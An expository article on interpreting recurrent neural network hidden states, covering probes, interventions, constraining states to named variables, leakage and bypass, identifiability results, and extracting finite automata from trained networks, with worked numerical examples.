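# Interpreting the hidden states of recurrent networks, and whether constraining them to named variables helps

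## What a hidden state is and what it means to name its variables

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is the network's only memory, so the tenth word of a sentence or the tenth day of a rainfall record can affect later outputs only through it. Engineers have used such networks for translation, speech recognition and river forecasting, and psychologists have fitted them to the choices of people and animals.

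Training adjusts the network's weights to make its outputs accurate, but it doesn't assign a meaning to any number in the hidden state. The trained network's state is several hundred unlabeled numbers that change at every step. Some researchers try to work out what these numbers represent after training. Others design the network so that its state consists of a few named quantities, such as soil moisture or the reward a rat expects from a lever. Experiments are needed to determine whether this constraint makes the network less accurate, and whether the variables still represent the quantities they are named after once the network is trained.

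### The update and the output

Write xₜ for the input at step t and hₜ for the hidden state after that step. A recurrent network then consists of two functions, an update and an output:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

The network applies the same f at every step. In the simple version that Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, f multiplies the input by one matrix of weights and the old state by another, adds the results to a constant, and squashes each component to between −1 and 1: hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b). In a network that predicts text, g turns the state into a probability for each possible next word.

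The order of the components in a hidden state is arbitrary, because shuffling them and rearranging the weights to match gives the same network. When Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) designed *LSTMVis*, a program for plotting hidden states, they abandoned an early heat-map display partly because it drew attention to components that happened to be adjacent.

Much of the work on reading recurrent networks concerns the LSTM, short for "long short-term memory". It carries two vectors, a cell state c and an output vector h, and "hidden state" usually covers both. The lecture slides of Fleuret, *LSTM and GRU*, give its equations, of which the last two matter most here (multiplication goes component by component):

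cₜ = forget gate × cₜ₋₁ + input gate × candidateₜ

hₜ = output gate × tanh(cₜ)

Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes at every step from the current input and the previous h. A cell component keeps its value while its forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0. A forget gate of 0 erases the old value. The output gate sets how much of the cell passes into h. A later, simpler design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), uses a single state vector and the rule hₜ = z × hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) × candidateₜ, which is a weighted average of the old state and a proposed new one.

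### The same behaviour with one number and with two

Fix the GRU's gate z at ½, let the candidate be the input itself, and the state becomes a running average simple enough to compute by hand:

hₜ = ½hₜ₋₁ + ½xₜ

If the state starts at 0 and the inputs are 8, 4, 6 and 2, each step adds half the previous state to half the current input. The four states are 0 + 4 = 4, 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. Recent inputs count for more than old ones, and the output is the state, so we can interpret this network without a special method.

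Now take a second network whose state is a pair of numbers, a and b, both starting from 0:

aₜ = ½bₜ₋₁ + 1½xₜ

bₜ = ½aₜ₋₁ − ½xₜ

yₜ = ½(aₜ + bₜ)

| Step | Input | State of the one-number network | a | b | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 12 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 11 | −1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The outputs agree for every input sequence because adding the two update equations and halving the sum gives the running-average rule. Yet neither number is the average. The average is 4 at steps 1 and 2, while a falls from 12 to 4 and b rises from −4 to 4. Knowing a alone is not enough to predict the network's output.

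Both networks are linear, meaning that the new state is a matrix times the old state plus a matrix times the input. MIT's course chapter *Recurrent Neural Networks* presents this family as the starting point for recurrent networks. One can mix the components of a linear network's state with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the weights, so infinitely many different states are compatible with the same behaviour.

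*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the problem to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. A program's memory is also a very long list of numbers, and people can understand it by dividing it into variables and thinking about them one at a time. Without the original variable names, the engineer has to find where the memory divides before working out what each part means. In the two-number network, the useful variables are half the sum of a and b (the average) and half their difference (which runs 8, 0, 6, −1 and never affects any output), rather than a and b themselves.

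### Four degrees of inspectability

People call a state interpretable on the strength of very different evidence. Four claims are worth keeping apart, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. An observer can decode some quantity from the state.
2. An observer can predict the state's next value from a description in words.
3. Changing the state by hand changes the network's behaviour as the interpretation predicts.
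4. An observer can derive the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on test data.

The two-number network meets all four. The average can be decoded as half the sum of a and b. The rule "the average moves halfway towards each new input" predicts its next value. If an experimenter adds 1 to both a and b after some step, the rule implies that the output will be 1 higher at once, ½ higher after the next input and ¼ higher after the one after that, and the equations give the same result. To calculate the accuracy, suppose the task is to estimate a fixed quantity from independent noisy readings. The network gives the latest reading a weight of ½, the one before it ¼, then ⅛ and so on. The squares of these weights sum to ⅓, so after a long run the expected squared error is one third of the variance of the noise.

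Trained networks seldom come near this. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with at most 1,408 parameters. For most of the larger ones, no one has yet found a way to derive the network's accuracy from its weights that competes with simply testing it.

### Probes

Researchers usually decode a hidden state with a probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the state. They run the trained network on many inputs, save the state at each step, and label it with the true value of the quantity. They then fit the probe to these pairs, keeping the network's weights frozen, and measure the probe's accuracy on states it has not seen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the state's components plus a constant. For components a and b, one example is half of a plus half of b, with a constant of zero.

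Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used probes to choose between two accounts of how a trained GRU with 15 hidden components worked out bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). The network could solve the inner bracket first and store the earlier results, so that the current value after the 3 is −1. Or it could keep a running total of the whole expression, flipping signs where the brackets require it, so that the value after the 3 is 6. Each strategy fixes a number for every step, and they trained linear probes to recover both series. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probes' readings correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values.

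This result goes further than decoding alone, because a verbal description specified in advance how the decoded value should change. The description was only approximately right, though. The decoded values changed smoothly where the running total jumps, and they fitted badly on expressions whose brackets pile up at the right-hand end. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists a stricter test, which is whether a person or another model, given such a description, can predict activations on different inputs from it alone.

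A successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe decoded. In the two-number network, a linear probe recovers half the difference between a and b without error, but that quantity has no effect on any output. Trained networks also hold information they do not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained LSTMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of them, so that tense could not help with any decision. They then probed the sentence vectors for tense. For an LSTM that summarised each sentence by its last hidden state, the probe was right 78% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For an LSTM of the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, the probe was right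 80% of the time.

Much of the surplus information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had pretrained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, using the full training data, accuracy for that design fell from 75% to 63%, which was still above chance.

A probe can also mislead if it is powerful enough to compute the quantity itself from other information in the state. For this reason, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using simple probes and subtracting the accuracy that the same probe reaches when trained on random labels. It also warns that a probe may fail only because the information is in a form too complicated for that probe to extract.

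### Interventions

An experimenter has to change a quantity to find out whether a network uses it. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) did this with a two-layer LSTM language model with 650 hidden units. It studied agreement between subject and verb across intervening nouns, as in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", where the network should give "suggests" a higher probability than "suggest". Probes on the upper layer's h vector predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. Their accuracy, averaged over the words of the sentence, was 90% when the network went on to choose the right verb and 62% when it chose the wrong one. In the failures, the information was often already poor at the subject, before any distracting noun.

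So the researchers stopped the network just after the subject, applied the probe, and calculated a small change to the state that would bring the probe's answer closer to the correct one. They made that change and let the network process the rest of the sentence. Its accuracy in choosing the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense sentences, while its predictions for other words barely changed. The correction required knowing the right answer in advance, so it is not a way to build a better language model. It is still a persuasive test of the probe, because if the probe had picked up information that the network carried but did not use, pushing the state along the probe's direction should not have improved the choice of verb.

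In the same experiments, probes trained on the state at the subject transferred poorly to the words that followed, where the network encoded the same information differently. A component's label may therefore not stay accurate throughout a sentence.

Another kind of intervention removes a quantity instead of correcting it. The experimenter subtracts the state's component along the probe's direction and checks how the output changes. In the two-number network, removing the average makes the output 0, while removing half the difference changes no output. Results from real networks are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that behaviour may stay the same only because the network used a second copy of the information, and that a crude removal can damage other quantities too. A successful intervention is therefore evidence that a quantity influences the output, but it may not explain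 the rest of the mechanism.

### Naming variables in advance

All the networks above except the hand-made ones have a free state, meaning that training alone determined what its components do. A designer can instead tie a component to a stated quantity before training, which makes it a named variable. For example, component 3 might be defined as soil moisture in millimetres.

The tie between a component and its named variable can be hard or soft. A hard constraint fixes the component's meaning through the architecture or the update equation, as when a designer writes hₜ = ½hₜ₋₁ + ½xₜ into the network and trains only the parts around it. A soft constraint adds a penalty during training, such as the squared gap between component 3 and a field measurement of soil moisture. Training can then accept a larger penalty in exchange for better forecasts, so the component may not match the variable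 it is named after.

Sharkey and colleagues see an advantage in building concepts in during training, because the components that carry them are more likely to have a causal role than anything a probe finds afterwards. That role is not guaranteed, since a name can fail in at least two ways.

In leakage, a named variable carries information beyond what its name says. Suppose the component named "running average" holds 3.5002, where 3.5 is the average and the final 2 is the latest input, stored in a decimal place that later layers can read. In bypass, an unconstrained part of the model computes what the named variables were meant to compute. For example, the "running average" component holds exactly 3.5, but the output comes from an unconstrained component.

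A probe would give both of these networks a perfect score, so interventions are a better test. If overwriting the named variable with the true value of its quantity makes the output markedly worse, leakage is a likely reason. If freezing the variable at a constant hardly changes the output, the model is bypassing it.

Work on these problems predates the terms now used to describe them. Barez and colleagues date Elman's analysis of the state trajectories of a simple recurrent network to 1991, and papers on extracting finite automata, machines with a short list of states and a table of transitions, to 1992 and 1996. Predictive representations of state date from 2001, and recurrent networks trained on that principle from 2017. Studies of single units in text-reading networks drew wide attention in 2015, and probing was most active between 2016 and 2019. Most of the hybrid models that combine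 learned components with named equations, in hydrology and in the study of choice, date from the 2020s. Among large sequence models, the transformer appeared in 2017 and Mamba, the best-known recent state-space model, at the end of 2023.

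## What theory says a named state can and cannot guarantee

Simple algebra and some theorems from control theory set limits on what naming a state can guarantee, and these limits can be worked out before training a network. They concern how far a network's behaviour determines its state, whether the named variables hold enough information for the task, and how much information a single number can hold besides the quantity it is named for.

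### How far behaviour fixes the state

A linear recurrent network has the form

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

yₜ = Chₜ

Take any invertible matrix P and define a new state kₜ = Phₜ. Multiplying the first equation by P and writing P⁻¹k in place of h gives

kₜ = (PAP⁻¹)kₜ₋₁ + (PB)xₜ

yₜ = (CP⁻¹)kₜ

This is another linear network with different weights and a different state, but its outputs match the original's for every input sequence. For example, if P has the rows (½, ½) and (½, −½), the state (a, b) of the previous section's two-number network becomes the running average and half the difference. Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, recall the classical converse that, apart from degenerate cases, any two linear networks with the same behaviour differ only by such a matrix.

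So the outputs of a linear network can't show that its third component is soil moisture. But if a weighted sum of the components equals soil moisture exactly, a designer can use those weights as the first row of P and fill in the other rows in any way that keeps P invertible. The first component of the new state is then soil moisture, and the network is as accurate as before, but the other components are still unnamed.

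Nonlinear units remove most of this freedom. In Elman's network, the new state is tanh(z), where z is the weighted sum of the input and the old state. For Ph to be the state of another tanh network, with the weights changed to match, P must satisfy P tanh(z) = tanh(Pz) for every z. The averaging matrix above does not meet this condition. For z = (2, 0), the first component of the left side is ½ × 0.964 = 0.482, while that of the right side is tanh(1) = 0.762.

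To find the matrices that pass, take two units, with z = (u, v), and let the first row of P be (p, q). The condition for that row is

p tanh(u) + q tanh(v) = tanh(pu + qv)

If v is 0 and u grows without bound, the left side approaches p, and the right side approaches 1 or −1, or stays at 0 if p is 0. So p must be 1, −1 or 0, and the same holds for q. They cannot both be nonzero, because large u and v of the right signs would then bring the left side close to 2, while the right side, a tanh, never exceeds 1. Since P is invertible, each row must contain exactly one 1 or −1, and the two rows must have it in different columns. Only eight matrices fit, and all they can do is reorder the units and flip their signs. One of them turns the state (0.3, 0.8) into (−0.8, 0.3).

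A ReLU unit outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which changes the condition to

p max(0, u) + q max(0, v) = max(0, pu + qv)

Setting u = 1 and v = 0 shows that p cannot be negative, and swapping the two values shows the same for q. If both were positive, u = 1 and v = −1 would give p on the left and a smaller number on the right. Each row therefore has one positive entry, of any size. The units of a ReLU network can be reordered and rescaled by positive factors, which could turn (2, 5) into (15, 1). Tran, Tran-Huu and colleagues prove both results for any number of units in *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024). *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that in a recurrent network, the matching between two states also has to be consistent over time, because every step reuses the same weights.

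These matrices change the state without changing the behaviour, and for tanh there are no others. Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, proved that if two recurrent tanh networks start from zero and give the same outputs for all inputs, they have the same number of units and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips. A linear unit with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3 behaves the same as one with weights of 1 and 6. In a tanh unit, the same change of weights alters the output, because 3 tanh(2x) levels off at 3 and 6 tanh(x) levels off at 6, even though both have a slope of 6 at zero.

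The theorem has conditions that trained networks may not meet. Every unit must feed some output directly, and no two units may have the same or opposite input weights. Counterexamples are easy to build without these conditions, and *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) does so for feedforward networks by adding units with zero outgoing weights, or by duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. The theorem also needs smooth units, so it does not cover ReLU. For feedforward ReLU networks whose layers never widen, Phuong and Lampert showed in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* that reordering and rescaling units are the only weight changes that preserve the network's function in general. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways in which particular weights can allow other changes.

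The bigger practical limitation is that the theorem compares networks with exactly equal behaviour, which two training runs never produce. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) stress in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* that recurrent networks with similar performance on the same task can still differ.

Nonlinear units give the individual components a special status, and some evidence suggests that this matters for interpretation. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, rotated the axes of image-recognition networks and counted how many of the resulting units matched a human concept. Rotation lowered the count only where a ReLU acted on the units. This special status does not guarantee that each unit has a single meaning. Sharkey and colleagues review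 many findings of single units that respond to several unrelated features, and no theorem about weights rules that out.

### Whether the named variables are enough

The named variables also have to contain what the task requires. Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues (2018), in *General Value Function Networks*, define a sufficient state as one that makes the history redundant for prediction. Writing s for the state and y for the outcome:

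p(yₜ₊ᵢ | sₜ) = p(yₜ₊ᵢ | sₜ, history up to t), for every i ≥ 0

The condition covers future outcomes as well as the current one, so a state can give the current output correctly and still fail the condition. Suppose the task is to output the mean of the last two rain-gauge readings, and the designer limits the state to one component, named "two-day mean". Readings of 8 then 4 give a mean of 6, and so do readings of 2 then 10. If the next reading is 6, the correct output is 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the state holds only the number 6 in both cases, so the network cannot produce both outputs.

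Suppose the readings are independent, with variance v. The latest reading differs from the two-day mean by half the difference between the two readings, and this half-difference has variance v/2. The next output contains half of the latest reading, so the expected squared error is at least v/8, a quarter of the output's variance. Adding a second named component, "latest reading", makes the state sufficient and removes the error.

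A model has no leakage if each named component carries only the information in its quantity, and no bypass if the past affects the output only through the named components. When both conditions hold, the forecast depends only on the named quantities, so it cannot beat the best forecast made from those quantities alone. If the quantities are not sufficient, even that forecast is worse than the best forecast from the full history, under a score that rewards accurate probabilities. A model whose named quantities are insufficient must therefore lose accuracy, leak information or let the past bypass the named components.

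The comparison here is with the best possible forecast, which a free network may not reach. With little training data, a model with clean but insufficient names could match or beat a free network, so equal accuracy does not prove leakage.

Most of the work on this problem concerns concept bottleneck models, which first predict labelled concepts from an input and then predict the output from those concepts. They are usually not recurrent, but the same argument applies to recurrent networks. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts don't cover. The model may then learn to encode the spread in its "tumour grade" value. If a doctor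 corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) responds to the same problem differently, proposing in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage be allowed. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will usually be inaccurate. Leakage is "benign" if the extra information sits in a part of the representation that an intervention on the concept does not change. In the rainfall example, the state would hold an exact two-day mean and a free component for whatever else the task needs. This seems a sensible design for someone who wants accuracy and correctable concepts. But it only partly explains the output, as Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges, and it gives up the claim that the names describe the whole state.

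Schlegel and colleagues distinguish objective from subjective states, which bears on the choice of variables to name. An objective state consists of quantities defined in human terms, such as a robot's position in metres and its heading. Someone has to specify these quantities, and may get them wrong or leave some out. A subjective state only has to be sufficient for predicting what matters to the task. For example, in a large empty room, a robot whose sensors reach a few metres needs to remember something about its last contact with a wall, but that memory need not be a position in metres.

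Sufficiency does not determine what each component of a state means, because any invertible re-encoding of a sufficient state is also sufficient. One compromise is to define a component by what it predicts. Schlegel and colleagues use the example of a power plant, where one component should equal the water temperature ten steps later. The designer imposes this as a soft constraint, with the later measurement as the target. The component's name then has a clear meaning, and anyone can check the component against the plant's records, but a given list of predictions is not guaranteed to be sufficient.

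### How much else one number can hold

A component can leak only if it has room for more than its named quantity. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. A rainfall mean between 0 and 100 mm, known to the nearest millimetre, has 101 possible values, which fit in 7 bits. The other 17 bits can distinguish 2¹⁷ = 131,072 values within each millimetre, enough for two more quantities with 101 values each.

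A model could use a component's last decimals to store information that the named variable lacks. Suppose the gauge readings are whole millimetres from 0 to 100, and the component holds the two-day mean plus the latest reading divided by 1,000. It holds 6.004 after readings of 8 and 4, and 6.010 after 2 and 10. Because the mean is always a multiple of one half, the update can separate the last decimals, recover the latest reading and average it with the next one. If the next reading is 6, the component becomes 5.006 in the first case and 8.006 in the second. Both means are correct, although the update could not have computed them from the previous mean alone, which was 6 in both cases. The component is never more than 0.1 mm from the true mean, so a chart of one against the other would look like an excellent match.

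It is less clear that training would find this code. The decoder's output has to drop back to zero every half millimetre, about 200 times over the range, and networks with smooth units tend to learn such functions poorly. A coarser code, such as raising the component by 0.3 mm whenever the latest reading was high, is easier to learn. The 17 bits are an upper limit on the spare room and a poor guide to how much of it a trained network will use.

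Rounding the component to the nearest half millimetre after each update closes the channel, since 6.004 and 6.010 both become 6. Rounding leaves the mean intact in this example, but the model loses the latest reading and incurs the v/8 penalty computed above. With other quantities, rounding also distorts the named variable. If soil moisture stands at 40 mm and falls by 0.4 mm a day, a model that rounds to whole millimetres computes 39.6, stores 40, and repeats this every day, so its soil never dries. Rounding also has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient-based training needs a substitute slope to adjust the weights that feed into it.

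Adding random noise is a gentler alternative. If a component has variance S and the designer adds Gaussian noise of variance N, later layers can get at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits from it per step, by Shannon's formula. For values spread evenly from 0 to 100 mm, S is 833 mm². Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm then gives a limit of 11.5 bits, and 0.23 mm gives 7. At 1 mm the limit is 4.9 bits, too few to represent the named quantity at 1 percent precision.

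Noise also builds up in a recurrent state. Under the running-average rule, old errors halve at each step, and the total variance settles at 4/3 of N. In a component that keeps its old value in full, the variances add, so noise of 0.23 mm a day grows to 2.3 mm after 100 days.

Neither method controls what the model uses the remaining bits for. A model restricted to whole millimetres can still store 7 instead of 6 to signal something else, though this creates a visible error in the named quantity. Fifty yes-or-no components can together hold 50 bits. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage persists in a weaker form with binary values. The "hard" models that Parisini and colleagues treat as free of leakage combine binary concepts with separate training, in which the part that predicts the concepts never receives a signal from the final task. This combination removes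 the training pressure to leak as well as most of the capacity for it.

### Tests for a claim that the names hold

Networks with identical outputs can have different states, so accuracy cannot confirm that a state matches its name. It can show how much the naming constraint increases error. To measure this, a researcher trains the named network and an unconstrained network of similar size on the same data, each from several random starts, and compares their errors on new data. If the named network does clearly worse, this suggests that the names are insufficient or that the constraint made training harder. If it does not, the names may be sufficient, or the model may be leaking or bypassing, so the researcher has to inspect the model's internals.

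The next test is to intervene, for example by overwriting the named variable with the true value of the quantity it names. Replacing the leaky component's value of 6.004 with the true mean of 6 erases the stored reading of 4. The decoder then recovers 0 instead of 4, so after a reading of 6 the model outputs 3 instead of 5.

Espinosa Zarlenga shows that leaky concept models can pass this test, responding well to corrections, if training has prepared them for such corrections. A researcher therefore also has to measure the information left over once the named quantity is known. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) does this by training one classifier on the true concept values and another on the model's values. If the model's values predict the output better, they contain extra information. For a recurrent state, one can subtract the true quantity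 from its component and train a probe on the remainder. In the rainfall example, the remainder is 0.004, and even a linear probe can recover the latest reading from it.

The table applies the tests to four models of the rainfall task, after readings of 8 and 4 and before a reading of 6.

| What the state contains | Accuracy price | Intervention | Information left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mean and exact latest reading | None | Changing the latest reading from 4 to 10 moves the next output from 5 to 8, as it should | None |
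| Exact mean only | At least v/8 | Replacing the mean with its true value changes nothing | None |
| Mean with the latest reading in its decimals | None | Replacing 6.004 with 6 moves the next output from 5 to 3 | The latest reading |
| Exact mean, and a free component that produces the output | None | Freezing the mean changes nothing | None in the mean, but the free component holds all that the task needs |

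When a probe finds nothing left over, that result is only as convincing as the probe is powerful. Measuring the remainder and checking that a true value does no harm both require the true value of the named quantity at each step. Without those measurements, a researcher can still compare accuracy and check whether interventions move the output in the expected direction, but leakage is much harder to rule out.

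## Experiments in which the correct state is known

For some tasks, a researcher can write down the state that a correct solution needs before training any network. For example, to reject every string of 0s and 1s that contains three 0s in a row, a network only has to remember how many 0s it has just read in a row and whether a run of three has already occurred. The researcher can then train a network on the task and check whether its hidden state carries this information, and in what form. These tasks are small and artificial, but a wrong interpretation is much easier to catch on them than in a language model, where nobody knows what the state should contain.

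### Extracting a finite automaton

A finite automaton for the three-zeros task needs four states:

| State | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 | Accept if the string ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no 0s at the end | B | A | Yes |
| B: one 0 at the end | C | A | Yes |
| C: two 0s at the end | D | A | Yes |
| D: three 0s in a row have occurred | D | D | No |

This language is the fourth of seven that Masaru Tomita used in 1982 to test a program for inferring automata from examples. Researchers still use the seven languages as benchmarks.

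Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained Elman's network to predict the next letter in strings from a small artificial grammar. When the network had barely enough hidden units, its hidden vectors fell into clusters that matched the nodes of the grammar. They noted that a network could recognise the grammar perfectly without this match. Giles and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted automata from trained networks by dividing the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals and treating each occupied cell of the resulting grid as a state. Some of these automata classified long new strings better than the networks they came from. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, found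 that one network could yield several automata, all consistent with the training strings, and proposed a rule of thumb for choosing among them.

A grid becomes impractical as networks grow, since three intervals on each of ten units already give 59,049 cells. Later work mostly uses clustering algorithms instead. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, describe a typical version:

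1. Run the trained network on a set of strings and save the hidden vector after every symbol.
2. Group the vectors into k clusters with the k-means algorithm, which places k centres so that the vectors lie close to their nearest centre.
3. For each cluster and each symbol, count which cluster the network moved to next, and keep only the most frequent destination.
4. Apply the network's own classifier to the centre of each cluster to decide whether that state accepts.

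On the string 01000, a good clustering puts the five saved vectors in clusters B, A, B, C and D. Suppose that, over all the strings, reading a 0 in cluster B led to cluster C 480 times and to cluster A 20 times. Step 3 writes C in the table and discards the other 20 cases, even though they show that cluster B contains vectors that the network treats differently.

Hou and Zhou tried this on the three-zeros task with four types of network, each with ten hidden components in each of three layers, and five training runs per type. They increased the number of clusters, k, until the automaton classified 70% of test strings correctly. Networks with a single gate needed 13.6 clusters on average, LSTMs 31.8 and Elman networks 72.2. For three of the five GRUs, even 200 clusters were not enough. Four states are enough for a perfect score, so these automata describe the task poorly, but the networks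 had not learned the task perfectly either. The automata from the single-gate networks agreed with their networks more often than with the correct answers, as a description of a network should.

### Kolen's objection and an answer based on behaviour

John Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that this kind of extraction can produce illusory automata, because the result depends on how the observer divides the space of hidden vectors. The running-average network from the first section illustrates the problem. Its state moves halfway towards each new input, so if it starts from 0 and reads only 0s and 1s, it stays between 0 and 1.

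An observer who divides this range at ½ finds a two-state automaton that remembers the last symbol, because h is at least ½ exactly when the last input was a 1. An observer who divides it into thirds finds a three-level counter that moves up a level after a 1 and down a level after a 0, stopping at the top and bottom. For example, any h in the middle third moves to the top third after a 1 and to the bottom third after a 0. Both tables predict the next cell without error, so step 3 above would not detect a problem. Quarters give a machine that remembers the last two symbols, and eighths one that remembers the last three, so the number of states depends on how the observer divides the range.

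One solution is to define states by the network's behavior. Two histories lead to the same state if the network gives the same output for both after every possible continuation. If the running-average network accepts a string when h ends at ½ or more, only the last symbol affects acceptance, so the two-state automaton is correct.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) built an extraction method on this idea in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. It uses L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton through queries. Most of the queries test whether the network accepts a particular string. On the three-zeros task, adding 00 leads to rejection after a single 0 but not after a 1, so those two histories belong to different states. Adding 0 leads to rejection after two 0s but not after one, so those histories also belong to different states.

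L* also requires checking that its proposed automaton matches the network on all strings, which no finite set of tests can settle. Weiss and colleagues approximate this check by dividing the hidden space coarsely and comparing the division with the proposed automaton. When the two disagree, the researchers run the network on the strings concerned to find out which is at fault. If the automaton is wrong, L* receives a counterexample, and if the division is too coarse, they refine it. The observer's division therefore guides the search without defining the automaton's states.

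The method recovered automata from LSTMs and GRUs trained on Tomita's languages and on larger random ones. It also found strings that networks misclassified despite perfect accuracy on their training and test sets. An LSTM trained to recognise email addresses, for example, accepted strings that were not addresses.

This answers only part of Kolen's objection, because a network's behaviour may not match any finite automaton. If the running-average network accepts when h is above 1/√2, a large enough automaton can match it on all strings up to any chosen length, but no finite automaton matches it on all strings. A definition based on behaviour also doesn't specify how the hidden vector stores the state, so a researcher can use it to establish that a network counts 0s without finding the count in the hidden vector.

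### Networks built with discrete states

Another response is to make the network's state discrete during training, so that the observer doesn't have to divide a continuous space into states. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Learning Finite State Machines with Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, observed that the clusters in ordinary networks blur on long strings until the network loses track of its state. They rounded the hidden units to fixed values at every step and, for training, replaced the slope of the rounding function with that of a smooth one. The rounded networks learned finite automata about as well as ordinary networks, and their states did not drift.

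Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a softer version, in which the network learns k vectors of its own, called centroids, and moves between them. An ordinary recurrent update first produces a provisional state u. The network then compares u with every centroid s₁, …, sₖ and turns the dot products into probabilities:

αᵢ = exp(u · sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(u · sⱼ / τ)

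hₜ = α₁s₁ + … + αₖsₖ

The temperature τ controls how close the new state comes to a single centroid. For example, with two one-number centroids, 1 and −1, and a provisional state of 1, setting τ = 1 gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so h = 0.76. At τ = ¼, the first probability exceeds 0.999 and h is almost exactly 1. Wang and Niepert proved that as τ approaches 0, a network with no memory other than h becomes a finite automaton.

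In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022) tested GRUs of this kind on the five of Tomita's seven languages for which an ordinary GRU reached perfect training accuracy within an hour. For all five, the network had 50 centroids available but used only as many as the smallest correct automaton has states, and counting transitions between centroids recovered that automaton. The result is much cleaner than Hou and Zhou's for the three-zeros language, though Wang and colleagues started from networks that had already fitted their training data.

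Balanced parentheses are harder, because they can be nested to any depth and no finite automaton can keep an unlimited count. Wang and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings nested up to five deep. On strings nested 10 to 20 deep, with lengths up to 100, an ordinary LSTM got 33.4% wrong. Adding centroids lowered the error to 25.5%. Adding both centroids and "peephole" connections, which let the gates read the cell state, lowered it to 0.1%. With about 1,000 training strings instead of 22,000, the three error rates were 47.2%, 34.7% and 18.9%.

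Plots of the best network show that it kept the count in the cell state, where a single component followed the nesting depth. Its vector h had two main values, one for accept and one for reject. The centroids constrain h but leave the cell state free, so this is a bypass in the sense of the first section. The bypass is harmless here because the depth is easy to read from the cell state, but someone who looked only at the discrete states would miss the part of the memory that the network uses to solve the task.

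Wang and colleagues also used LSTMs in their tests on real data, where the centroids again do not have to hold all the memory. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive and to recognise a handwritten digit from its 784 pixels, read one at a time. The table gives error percentages for LSTMs with peepholes. The last two rows are for networks that use something close to a single centroid instead of a weighted mixture of centroids.

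| State h | Film reviews | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 10.3 | 1.5 |
| Mixture of centroids | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| The most probable centroid | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| A centroid drawn at random by its probability | 11.0 | 6.7 |

The mixture did better than the free state, and the nearly discrete versions did worse. The mixture's weights α can vary continuously, so it is not really discrete and can carry extra information from step to step. These results suggest that the constraint does little harm to accuracy mainly while it remains loose. When Wang and colleagues put centroids into a GRU, which has no separate cell state to carry information, the error on digits was 13.6%, although training had not converged.

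Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2018) instead made networks discrete after training, in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They took networks that had learned to play video games and inserted a small bottleneck that reduces the hidden vector to a few allowed values. After further training, they read off a table of states and transitions. For a network that played Pong perfectly, the table had only three memory states and ten kinds of observation.

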